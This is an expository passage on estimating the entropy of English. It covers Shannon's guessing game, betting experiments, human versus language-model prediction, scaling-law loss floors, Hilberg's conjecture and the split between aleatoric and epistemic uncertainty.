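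Mahoney assumed that the figure for people would lie less than 60% of the way from Shannon's lower bound to his upper bound, which puts the entropy of English at about 1 bit per letter or less. In Shannon's 100-letter test, no letter took exactly three guesses, but three letters took four guesses and four took five, which is surely an accident of the small sample. Mahoney also tried smoothing the data by spreading the counts over neighbouring numbers of guesses. This moved the bounds to 0.68 and 1.43 bits, and his estimate to at most 1.1 bits. The 60% is extrapolated from a program that had no information about words or grammar, so the estimate is plausible but far from proven.

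### Shannon's game with more players

Small samples also bias the entropy bounds downward, because rare guess numbers often don't appear and the counts look more concentrated than they are. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, estimated that a reliable figure may take about 1,000 results for each context length, ten times as many as Shannon had. They recruited 683 people online to guess sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and collected 172,954 results.

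The players did about as well as Shannon's. Their first guesses were right less than 20% of the time at the start of a sentence and nearly 80% of the time at the hundredth character. The upper bound fell to 1.41 bits at the seventieth character, and a curve fitted to the results and extended to unlimited context gave 1.22, close to Shannon's 1.3. Two smaller replications that Ren and colleagues review, with one and two players, gave higher upper bounds of 1.6 to 1.67 bits. One of them found no improvement after 32 characters, but the larger experiment did find improvement beyond that point.

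### Bets instead of guesses

A guess doesn't show how confident the player is. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had people place Kelly's kind of bets on the next character instead, with each of the 27 symbols paying 27 times the stake. If *b* is the fraction of capital on the symbol that occurs, a starting capital of 1 grows after *n* characters to

$$S_n = 27^n\, b(x_1)\,b(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots b(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

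Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, gives the resulting estimate of the entropy:

$$\hat H = \log_2 27-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n$$

By Kelly's growth formula, this estimate equals the player's log loss, so betting measures in a person the same quantity that researchers measure in a language model. In the two imaginary texts, perfect gamblers would score 0.92 and 0.48 bits, even though their guess counts would be identical. A player who scores 1.3 bits per letter would, on paper, turn one dollar into about 10<sup>78</sup> dollars after 75 letters.

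Cover and King's main experiment used the Jefferson biography that Shannon had used. According to Ren and colleagues, the twelve players' estimates ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per letter. Two more players, who bet on longer passages from a psychology book, scored 1.26 and 1.30. Combining the bets on the biography gave 1.25 bits. Teahan and Cleary (1996) cite this figure in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, but Tune gives 1.34 for the same book.

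Averaging the players' stakes at each letter can give a lower log loss than the best player's if different people are good at different letters. The log loss of the average is never more than the average of the players' log losses, because the logarithm is concave. A replication in Malay, *On the entropy of the Malay language* (1981), also found that a committee can do better than individuals.

Mahoney objected that people tend to bet too much on unlikely events, which makes the estimate too high. For example, if one letter is 98% likely and the other 26 symbols share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.24 bits. A player who knows which letter is likely but stakes only 80% on it, spreading the rest evenly, has an average loss of 0.46 bits, almost twice as much. Betting is also laborious. When Ren and colleagues tried it online, most participants gave up before finishing, so the researchers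 went back to Shannon's game.

### People against language models

Letters are an unnatural unit of prediction for people and for most language models. *Experiments on predictability of word in context* reports that players guessing letter by letter almost always start with a tentative word. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared people and models on predicting tokens in random passages from web pages. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses. After each guess, the website showed the correct token and the person guessed the next one.

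The players were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, a model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller, did better than every player. At the time, people wrote much more coherently than models of that size. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing requires only one good continuation, while prediction also requires estimating how likely all the others are.

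The players had little practice, so their scores may understate what people can do. Seven of them made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their accuracy was still only 26% to 32%. That rules out a quick improvement, but it doesn't show how well a talented person could do after years of training, as professional go players have. Shlegeris and colleagues thought that some people might learn to beat the smaller models, but that even the best would be very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

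Unfamiliar tokens are a more serious problem. The players had not studied how the tokeniser divides words, so a player who had the right word in mind could still enter the wrong piece of it. The website rejected strings that were not tokens, and the researchers excluded the 6.3% of cases in which the right answer was impossible to enter. When they counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. This may be because the players no longer had to guess word pieces, but the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict unusually well. In an earlier experiment that Shlegeris and colleagues describe, 50 people predicting a podcast transcript were together right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2. The finding that models predict better than people is therefore well supported, but the rules of the game account for part of the 27-point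 gap between the players and GPT-3.

Accuracy also ignores everything except the favourite, so the researchers ran a separate experiment to estimate human perplexity. No one can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but people can compare two. In each round, 54 participants in all saw the beginning of a text and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one from GPT-2 small. They stated how likely each was relative to the other, choosing from eleven levels between 1% and 99%. Such ratios are enough to recover the probability *h* that a person gives to the real token *y*:

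$$h(y)=\frac{1}{\sum_x h(x)/h(y)}$$

In the Walden example, "green" is half as likely as "blue", and "clear" and "still" are each a quarter as likely. These ratios, plus 1 for "blue" itself, add up to 2, so the probability of "blue" is 1/2. To avoid asking about the whole vocabulary, the researchers sampled a few alternatives from GPT-2 small and weighted each answer according to how likely the model was to produce that alternative.

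People had a higher estimated perplexity than GPT-2, but this is weaker evidence than the accuracy result. The method assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, and the estimate uses only 120 contexts. Some participants found the scoring hard to understand. The eleven levels also limited how confident an answer could be, and people who know the language well may still be bad at expressing their knowledge as percentages, as in the betting experiments. A sampling error could instead make a predictor's log loss look up to about half a bit better than it is. The experiment still improved on a widely quoted estimate that humans have a perplexity of 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. That estimate came from asking people how human various sentences sounded, then extending a fitted curve far beyond the models that produced the sentences.

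People read predictable words faster, so reading times allow a comparison with models that requires neither tokens nor percentages. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that better language models explained reading times better until about 2022. The relationship then reversed, because stronger models predict words much better than readers do. Oh and Linzen attribute the models' advantage to memory. Llama 3 learned from as many as 15 trillion words, while a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by the age of 12. Models also have access to the exact wording of a long text, and when a passage repeats, they give its words probabilities close to 1, while people predict them less accurately. However, reading times reflect what people predict at normal reading speed, and people may be able to predict better in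 a guessing game.

The most recent version of Shannon's game compares people and models in bits per character. In *Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), 184 volunteers guessed sentences from Ukrainian news articles, starting with 70 characters of context. Their guesses gave an upper bound on entropy of 1.20 bits. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had a log loss of 0.72 bits on the same sentences, which were published after its training data ended. The model even had to predict capitals and punctuation, which the players' version left out.

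The estimate from human guessing depends heavily on which sessions count. Lavreniuk and colleagues removed 30 suspicious sessions, since some players had looked the sentences up, and then the worst 65% of the rest, arguing that many volunteers were not trying hard. Keeping that 65% gives a bound of 1.83 bits, while using only the best tenth of sessions gives 0.33. Ren and colleagues had also dropped the worst half of their sessions, which lowered their estimate by about 0.2 bits. Sessions in the Ukrainian experiment averaged only about 25 characters, so keeping the best ones favors easy passages and lucky guesses as well as skill, and the result is no longer a true upper bound.

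The comparison also uses two different measures. The model's 0.72 bits is a log loss, but the human figure of 1.20 bits comes from guess counts, which overstate the uncertainty of a player whose confidence varies from letter to letter. In Mahoney's simulation of the Hardy novel, the bound from guess counts was almost 0.4 bits above the program's log loss. This difference in measurement could explain some of the model's apparent lead over people. A fairer test would rank the model's predictions and compute Shannon's bound for both.

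## Does language models' prediction loss approach a floor?

Language models keep getting better at predicting text, but each improvement takes more resources than the one before. The curve of loss against model size flattens, and many researchers take the level it is approaching to be the entropy of text. No one can observe that level, but the losses of real models bound the entropy from above, and researchers have several ways of extrapolating the curve.

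### When a loss is a valid bound

The bound holds only if the model has not seen the test text before. A model that has memorised a passage can give every word a probability near 1, so its loss there can fall far below the entropy. To reduce this risk, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested models on web pages from a crawl in August 2026. They kept only pages that mention a date from that summer, and only one page from each group of web domains. The models may still have memorised some of the text, because new pages can contain old quotations and standard wording.

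Five of the models were also tested on web pages from 2019, and all five had higher losses on those than on the new pages. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, averaged 0.69 bits per character on the 2019 pages and 0.57 on the new ones. Memorisation should have lowered the losses on the 2019 pages, so the new pages were probably easier to predict.

Loss also depends on the kind of text. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, found the lowest losses per token on children's stories, higher losses on fiction from Reddit, and the highest on modern poetry. A lower loss on a different kind of text is therefore not a better estimate of the same floor.

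Tokenisers cause a smaller problem, even when researchers report losses per character. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues let each model read up to 1,024 tokens of a page, and that many tokens cover more text with some tokenisers than with others. So the Pythia models predicted 432,878 characters and the Qwen models 429,055. This difference of about 1% hardly affects the comparison, but it could matter when two models are nearly tied.

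### The constant in a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learned from. The usual form is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of training tokens. Researchers train many models and choose the five constants that best fit their losses. The *N* term is the penalty for the model's limited size, and the *D* term is the penalty for limited data. Both shrink towards zero as the model and its data grow, leaving only *E*.

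Since log loss is entropy plus KL divergence, *E* can naturally be read as the entropy and the two penalties as the divergence, which is how *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) reads them. The paper also derives a version of the law in which only the larger penalty counts, so enlarging a model far beyond what its data can support does not lower the loss.

Equating *E* with the entropy of text assumes that larger models and more data would eventually remove every error. If the training method leaves some error that neither can remove, *E* includes that error and is higher than the entropy. If the true loss curve bends beyond the largest model in the fit, *E* could be too high or too low.

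The penalties also shrink slowly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted exponents for model size that ranged from 0.19 to 0.31 across families of public models. At those rates, halving the distance to the floor requires between 9 and 38 times as many parameters. Even very large models therefore remain some way above the floor, and researchers have to estimate it by extrapolation.

The best-known estimate comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the Chinchilla model. They estimated *E* at about 1.69 nats per token, or 2.44 bits. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published plots, refitted the formula and got about 1.82 nats, or 2.63 bits. In terms of perplexity, this raised the estimated floor from 5.4 equally likely tokens to 6.2.

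Besiroglu and colleagues traced the faulty fit to two causes. The program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, and Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants in the paper enough to bias the law's predictions. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500.

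The Chinchilla study was mainly designed to work out how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that its advice holds up when the details of the analysis change. Researchers can check that advice by training models of different sizes, but they can't measure *E* directly because it would be the loss of an infinitely large model.

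### Why the floor is hard to pin down

Here is an invented example. Three scaling laws have different floors, and their other constants make them agree exactly for models with 1 billion and 100 billion parameters:

| Floor | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.700 | 0.552 | 0.459 | 0.363 |
| 0.20 | 0.700 | 0.560 | 0.459 | 0.334 |
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.567 | 0.459 | 0.301 |

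The laws' predicted losses differ by at most 0.015 over a hundredfold range of sizes, even though one law has no floor. Slight chance variation in a training run could hide a difference that small. The predictions differ clearly only at sizes far beyond the data.

Real fits have the same weakness. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models that predict text one character at a time, in six sizes, and tested how well a scaling law could predict the losses of a size left out of the fit. The typical error was 0.0290 bits with a floor of 0.593 bits per character and 0.0303 bits with a floor of 0.638. The difference in error is so small that these models' losses offer little reason to prefer one floor to the other.

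The choice of formula adds more uncertainty. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with a rival curve on the same training runs, and the two accounted for 99.5% and 99.8% of the variation in loss. But when extended to model sizes outside the fit, the Chinchilla formula had errors about three times as large as the rival's. At the farthest extrapolation, the two were about equally inaccurate.

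Sometimes a better model achieves a loss below an estimated floor. In one of their comparisons, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used an earlier estimate of the floor for the 2019 web pages, 0.630 bits per character, but they also measured a loss of 0.602 for GLM-4.5-Base on those pages. If that model had not seen the pages in training, the estimate was too high.

Finally, *E* depends on how much context the models have, because a perfect predictor given 500 characters generally has a higher loss than one given 5,000. A scaling law fitted to models with short contexts estimates the floor for short contexts, however large the models are.

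### Current estimates

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated two floors, for different texts and different amounts of context. One was for the study of their own character-level models, which they trained on educational web pages and which see at most 512 characters. They estimated this floor by extrapolating the losses of public models with the same short context. The other was for the web pages from August 2026, with contexts of up to about 1,000 tokens. In bits per character, the figures are:

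| Text and context | Estimated floor | Lowest loss among the reported models |
|---|---|---|
| Character study, up to 512 characters | 0.593 | 0.638 (Kimi-K2-Base) |
| Recent web pages, up to about 1,000 tokens | 0.458 (range 0.375 to 0.481) | 0.481 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base) |

The paper gives the floor for recent text as 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. For tokens of 4.7 characters, that floor equals 2.15 bits per token, the same uncertainty as a choice among 4.4 equally likely tokens.

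To get the range, the researchers fitted one shared floor to 28 sets of models from five families. They then tried other floors, refitting each family's other constants each time, and kept every floor whose squared error was within about 26% of the minimum. This allowed floors of up to 0.508 bits, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had reached a loss of 0.481, so they cut the range off there. About 5% of that model's loss is still reducible at the central estimate, and 22% at the bottom of the range. The reducible share could be larger than 22%, because the range is based on the assumption that the losses follow power laws.

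Zhong and colleagues measured Llama-3.3-70B's loss on 925 Reddit stories of roughly 100 to 2,500 tokens, without extrapolating to a perfect model. The average was 2.56 nats (3.69 bits) per token, or 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character if a token is 3 to 4 characters, as they assume. The loss is much higher than on the recent web pages, but the model is older and the text is fiction, so the two figures don't conflict.

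They also proposed an explanation for the number. Suppose a reader divides a story into at most four parts, each of those into at most four smaller parts, and so on down to single tokens. If every way of placing the divisions is equally likely, the resulting tree has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to Llama's loss. The calculation also matched the losses on children's stories, using trees that branch less, and on poetry, using trees that branch more. The researchers chose the amount of branching by comparing part sizes, not losses, which makes the match more impressive.

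However, the agreement between the tree's entropy and the model's loss may be partly a coincidence, because it depends on the typical length of a modern token. The tree's entropy depends only on the amount of branching, whatever the smallest pieces are. If the tokeniser split the text into single characters, the tree would still have 2.5 nats per piece, but the model's loss per piece would be several times smaller.

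### Loss keeps falling with more context

Shannon thought the entropy per letter was close to levelling off at about 100 letters of context. Scheibner and colleagues tested this at much greater lengths, using 30,000 web documents of at least 4,096 tokens (nearly 20,000 characters). They measured how the loss at each position depended on the amount of text before it. Their models were OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model of their own, trained on far less data.

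With 100 characters of context, the losses were within Shannon's bounds. They kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest contexts in the study, with no sign of levelling off. Beyond 1,000 characters, the three public models had almost identical losses, even though they differ in size, training data and tokeniser. The researchers' own model had somewhat higher losses and was limited to 2,048 tokens, but its loss curve had a similar shape. Oddly, the models' losses differed most at contexts under 100 characters, where spelling and grammar should matter most.

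OLMo had a much higher loss on poems from Project Gutenberg than on web pages or Wikipedia, and on the poems the loss seemed to reach a real plateau. A poem's earlier lines may reveal little about its later ones, or the models may have learned less from poetry in training. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

A model's loss can fall as it reads a document even if the entropy does not. The model may be learning about a kind of text that it knew poorly at the start, while a perfect predictor would gain nothing from the same pages. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) note in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that Scheibner and colleagues tested models on different collections from those used in training, so one cannot expect the losses to converge to the entropy of the training text.

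Scheibner and colleagues therefore also looked for long-range connections without using a model. They counted pairs of characters at various distances and calculated how much knowing one character helps predict the other. Most of this information disappeared within 5 to 10 characters, but on web pages a little remained at distances of thousands of characters, where doubling the distance reduced it by only about 8%. On Wikipedia, less remained, and it seemed to fall off faster after about 1,000 characters.

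Such a trace could come from specific references to earlier passages, or just from a shared topic, since a page that begins with chemistry probably ends with it. If a shared topic were the whole explanation, the loss would level off once the model had identified the topic precisely. The curves for web pages had not levelled off by 10,000 characters. Scheibner and colleagues conclude that if topics are the explanation, the uncertainty left within a topic must be less than half a bit per character.

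### Where the uncertainty is concentrated

The average loss hides large differences between tokens. With short contexts, few of OLMo's predictions on web pages were close to certain. As the context grew, a distinct group of tokens with almost zero entropy appeared. The growth of this group accounted for about half of the fall in average entropy, and a small decrease across the remaining tokens accounted for the rest.

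Repetition probably explains the nearly certain tokens better than ordinary spelling and grammar do, because a model can use those rules with short contexts too. Long documents repeat names and phrases, and models are very good at continuing a phrase they have already seen.

The surprisals have a long, nearly exponential tail. In an exactly exponential distribution, the 37% of tokens with above-average surprisal would account for 74% of the total. The real distribution has more tokens near zero, so its loss is even more concentrated. Most of the loss therefore comes from a minority of tokens, and within words it falls mostly on the first letters, as the guessing games showed.

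Models do not improve evenly across these tokens as they grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by difficulty and found that separately trained copies of a model come to agree much faster on the easy tokens than on the hard ones as model size increases. This may be one reason losses approach the floor so slowly.

### Could the entropy rate be zero?

In 1990, the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's results on logarithmic scales and saw that about a dozen points lay roughly on a straight line. As Dębowski (2018), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, recounts, Hilberg conjectured that the entropy of a block of *n* characters grows in proportion to the square root of *n*, however long the block:

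$$H(n) \approx c\sqrt{n}$$

The average entropy per character is then $c/\sqrt{n}$, which tends to zero, so the entropy rate is zero. The uncertainty about the next character, $H(n+1)-H(n)$, is about $c/(2\sqrt{n})$, which also tends to zero. Someone who had read an infinitely long text could predict the next character with certainty. Dębowski calls this unrealistic, but adds that "we may be wrong".

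Even if the entropy rate were zero, no real text would be fully predictable. Suppose that the square-root law holds and that the next character has 1 bit of entropy after 100 characters, which makes *c* equal to 20. The next character still has 0.1 bits after 10,000 characters and 0.01 bits after a million. The total entropy also keeps growing, and reaches 2,000 bits at 10,000 characters, the same as 2,000 tosses of a fair coin. Every model and every reader has a finite context, so each would still have some irreducible loss.

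Early support for the conjecture came from short stretches of text. Ebeling and Pöschel (1994), in *Entropy and Long range correlations in literary English*, counted strings of characters in *Moby Dick* and Grimms' fairy tales and found that a square-root law described the entropy reasonably well. But they could only use strings of up to 26 characters, because longer ones rarely repeat within a book. They also assumed that the entropy rate was negligible over that range, so their results cannot distinguish a small positive rate from zero.

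In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models with no constant term, so the predicted loss approaches zero. The curves of Scheibner and colleagues are also consistent with a limit of zero, though they fall much more slowly than the square-root law would predict from shorter contexts. However, *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) treats language as the output of randomly generated grammars and fits the same curves with positive floors. A limited stretch of curve is compatible with very different endpoints, as in the invented table of scaling laws.

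Some researchers also took repetition as evidence that the entropy rate might be zero, because the longest string that appears twice in a text grows faster with the text's length than it would in a purely random sequence. According to *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023), later proofs showed that this growth implies a zero rate only for a kind of Rényi entropy, not for Shannon entropy. The paper also constructs random processes that have a zero entropy rate and obey Hilberg's law, so the conjecture is at least mathematically coherent.

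Most researchers nevertheless suppose that the rate is positive, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes the original conjecture as "now considered too strong". A weaker version adds a term that grows steadily with the length of the text:

$$H(n) \approx hn + cn^{\beta}, \qquad 0<\beta<1$$

Here *h* is the entropy rate, which can be positive. The weaker conjecture concerns the information that two neighbouring blocks of length *n* share, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

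$$2H(n)-H(2n) \approx (2-2^{\beta})\,c\,n^{\beta}$$

The steady term cancels, so neighbouring stretches of text can share more and more information as they get longer, whether or not the entropy rate is zero. Dębowski proved that this happens if a text of length *n* describes about $n^{\beta}$ independent facts and keeps returning to them. Novels and histories plausibly work this way, since they introduce new people and events but are mostly about those already introduced. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that the power law may hold across languages, based on estimates from text compression.

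Even the power law is in doubt. In *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, Tanaka-Ishii (2026) estimated Rényi entropies from how often strings of length *n* recur in novels. For *The Hermit of Far End*, which has almost 600,000 characters, a power of the logarithm of *n* fitted the estimates better than a power of *n*. Tanaka-Ishii left out the linear term *hn* because the available strings were too short to separate it from the rest, and considers it an open question whether *h* is positive.

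Better language models can't show that the entropy rate of text is positive, because their losses are only upper bounds on it. If a loss curve levels off, the models may have stopped improving before learning all the patterns in the text. The argument for a positive rate is instead based on how people write. If writers keep adding, at a steady rate, details that no earlier text could reveal, such as the score of yesterday's match, then the uncertainty per character cannot fall to zero. That seems very likely for newspapers and ordinary web pages. It is less obvious for an infinitely long text by a single author, which the mathematical definition requires.

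### Predicting how fast the loss falls

Scaling laws describe how quickly losses fall, but their exponents normally come from fitting curves to trained models. Cagnetta and colleagues derived the exponent for training data from two properties of the text. One is how quickly the entropy of the next token falls as the context grows. If $H_n$ is the entropy given *n* tokens of context, they assume that

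$$H_n-H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

The other is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, which they assume is in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. (This *β* is not the exponent in Hilberg's law.)

The argument then has three steps. A model that learns from *P* tokens sees each connection through random noise of about $1/\sqrt{P}$. It can detect a connection only if the connection is stronger than the noise, which limits the useful context to a length of about

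$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to the entropy given $n^*$ tokens of context. Putting $n^*$ into the formula for the entropy gives

$$L(P)-H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

More data thus helps mainly by letting the model use text from further back. Consistent with this, Scheibner and colleagues saw that their model's loss at short contexts settled early in training, while its loss at long contexts fell much more gradually.

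Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in a set of Wikipedia articles called WikiText:

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Data needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 136 times as much |

They then trained models from scratch on different amounts of each text. The losses fell at about the predicted rates, and the estimated exponents were consistent with the predictions over most of the range tested. The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths coincide after rescaling, and they largely did. These results strongly support the theory because the researchers did not adjust any constants to fit the loss curves.

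However, the measurements partly depend on language models. Counting cannot give the entropy for long contexts, so the researchers estimated *γ* from the losses of their best-trained models. Several kinds of model gave similar values, which suggests that *γ* is a property of the text. The value of *β* for WikiText is less certain, because the connections weaken at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that. The researchers used the rate for short distances, which was the range their models could use.

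With the amounts of data in these experiments, the useful context was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Leading models are trained on trillions of tokens and accept more than 100,000 at once, and no one has tested the theory at that scale. The theory also doesn't predict the floor, which is the entropy rate $H_\infty$. The formula includes $H_\infty$ only as a quantity to subtract, and the rescaling of the curves treats it as zero. That approximation is good enough over a few sentences, because the loss is still falling steeply and the limit has little effect on the shape of the curve.

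## Is the remaining uncertainty in the text or in the predictor?

Once someone has written a text, its next word is fixed, and the writer knows what it is. If a perfect predictor still has 2 bits of uncertainty about that word, the figure depends on what the predictor can see as well as on the text.

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice), which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge), which comes from ignorance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) introduces the distinction in detail. For a language model, the two kinds correspond to the two parts of log loss. The entropy of the next token given the context is aleatoric, because it remains even for a predictor that knows the true distribution. The KL divergence is the extra loss from epistemic uncertainty,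 which a better predictor with the same context would not have.

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that uncertainty about a fair dice roll is purely aleatoric for someone with no further information, but that someone who could measure every relevant physical quantity would have no uncertainty at all. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss and concludes that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is only clear within a particular model of the situation. Anyone who calls uncertainty about text irreducible should therefore specify the context, the population of writers and the predictor's computing power.

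### What the context leaves out

Suppose that a diary entry begins "I tossed a coin this morning and it landed on", and that the writer reports the result honestly. A reader who has seen only these words has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one, and studying other people's diaries won't reduce it. The writer has none. If *X* is the text so far, *Y* the next word and *Z* some extra information, then learning *Z* removes an average of

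$$I(Y;Z\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,Z)$$

bits. This is the conditional mutual information. Here *Z* is the result of the toss, and it removes 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the writer misreports one toss in ten, someone who watched the toss still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the word, so *Z* removes only 0.53 bits. If *Z* is the weather that morning, it removes nothing.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* applies this formula to whole answers. It defines a task's reliability ceiling as the fraction of the answer's entropy that the prompt removes, $R^*=I(X;Y)/H(Y)$, and divides the rest into two gaps:

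$$1-R^*=\frac{I(C_r;Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}+\frac{I(C_u;Y\mid X,C_r)}{H(Y)}$$

The resolvable gap comes from missing context $C_r$ that someone could supply, such as a relevant document or the user's preferred style. The subjective gap comes from matters of taste $C_u$ that have no settled answer.

Suppose an answer has 8 bits of entropy. The prompt removes 5 bits, documents could remove 2 more, and the remaining 1 bit is a matter of taste. The ceiling is 62.5%, the resolvable gap is 25% and the subjective gap is 12.5%. The paper proves that extra context cannot raise the ceiling by more than the resolvable gap if it carries no information about the subjective part. Searching for documents could therefore raise this ceiling to at most 87.5%.

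By this account, arithmetic and fully specified programs have neither gap, factual questions and medical diagnoses have only the resolvable gap, and creative writing has both the resolvable and the subjective gap. This classification concerns whether an answer is acceptable, not its exact wording. Many different programs can pass the same tests, so the next token of a program can be uncertain even when it is clear what the program should do.

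As evidence, the paper compares the best models' scores on published benchmarks. The top scores clustered well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks, while on mathematics benchmarks with exact checking they clustered only near 100%. A subjective floor in writing would explain this pattern, but the scores also depend on how graders mark writing, so the evidence is weak.

The boundary between the two gaps is also less clear for predicting a word than for judging its quality. Even if no word in a poem is objectively best, the poet did write a particular one, and a predictor who knew the poet's tastes and had read the earlier drafts could remove some of the uncertainty that the paper would call subjective. The equation also includes only the two kinds of context, so it implies that together they determine the answer completely. If a writer chooses between two equally good words on a whim,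 that is true only if the whim counts as context.

### How much writers differ

The true distribution also depends on whose writing the model is predicting. If half of a population always writes "soda" and the other half always writes "pop", a predictor that doesn't know who is writing has 1 bit of uncertainty, and learning who the writer is removes it. If everyone instead chose between the two words with equal probability, the overall probabilities would be the same, but knowing the writer would not help.

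Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, tested how well language models reproduce the variety in people's answers. They used the Provo Corpus, a collection of 55 short English passages from news, fiction, science and other sources. For each of 2,687 places in these passages, about 40 people had read the text up to that point and suggested the next word. Ilia and Aziz compared the distribution of these answers, *p*, with a model's distribution, *q*, using the total variation distance:

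$$\text{TVD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_w|p(w)-q(w)|$$

The distance is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. As a standard for comparison, the researchers also split the people at each place into two groups and measured the distance between the groups:

| Compared with people's answers | Average distance |
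|---|---|
| Another group of people | 0.42 |
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 separate times | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, asked once for 40 options | 0.82 |

The distance of 0.42 between people is partly due to small samples. Each group had only about 20 answers, so a rare word often appeared in just one group. The models' distances from people were clearly larger. Ilia and Aziz found that they had to replace about 60% of GPT-2's distributions with human ones before its distances resembled those between people.

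GPT-2 did well when the grammar nearly forced a particular word, such as the preposition that belongs with a verb. It did worst where people's answers varied most. Grouping words by part of speech or by meaning gave similar results, so the models weren't just choosing different synonyms. Further training on some of the Provo passages did not help (0.66). Ilia and Aziz suggest that the models do poorly because most contexts occur only once in the training text, so a model rarely sees several continuations of the same passage. They attribute ChatGPT's larger distance to the later training that turned it into an assistant, but it differs from the other models in other ways too. All of these models are several generations old.

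People's answers are also an imperfect stand-in for the true distribution, since models learn from what writers wrote and not from what people guess. Ilia and Aziz compared the probability of the most likely word with how often it was the original word in the passage. The average mismatch was 2 percentage points for GPT-2 and 14 for people's answers. They consider this a sign that the test is unreliable when several words are acceptable. The mismatch may also be larger for people because, when asked for a next word, they choose obvious ones more often than writers do.

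The experiment also can't distinguish the two explanations of "soda" and "pop", because each person gave only one answer at each point in the text. Ilia and Aziz treated all the answers as draws from a single distribution and acknowledged that they couldn't easily check this assumption.

### Determined but unpredictable

The billionth digit of π has zero entropy in Shannon's sense, because it can have only one value. If a predictor can't calculate the digit in the time available, the best it can do is assign each possible digit a probability of 10%, for a loss of 3.32 bits. More computation would remove this uncertainty, even with the same context.

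A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random seed into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose it turns a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the output. A predictor with unlimited time could try all 2<sup>256</sup> seeds and discard those that did not match the output so far. After somewhat more than 256 bits of output, probably only one seed would be left, and the predictor could compute the rest of the string. But if the generator is secure, no program that runs in a practical amount of time can predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist, but no one has proved it.

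Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore define entropy relative to a time limit *T*. They consider every program *P* that can assign a probability to the data *X* within that limit, and choose the one that minimises the length of the program plus the expected surprisal of the data:

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}[-\log_2P(X)]\big\}$$

The surprisal term for this best program is the time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}[-\log_2P^*(X)]$, which measures how unpredictable the data remains for the predictor. The program's length in bits, $S_T(X)=|P^*|$, is the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"). It measures how much structure the predictor can usefully learn from the data.

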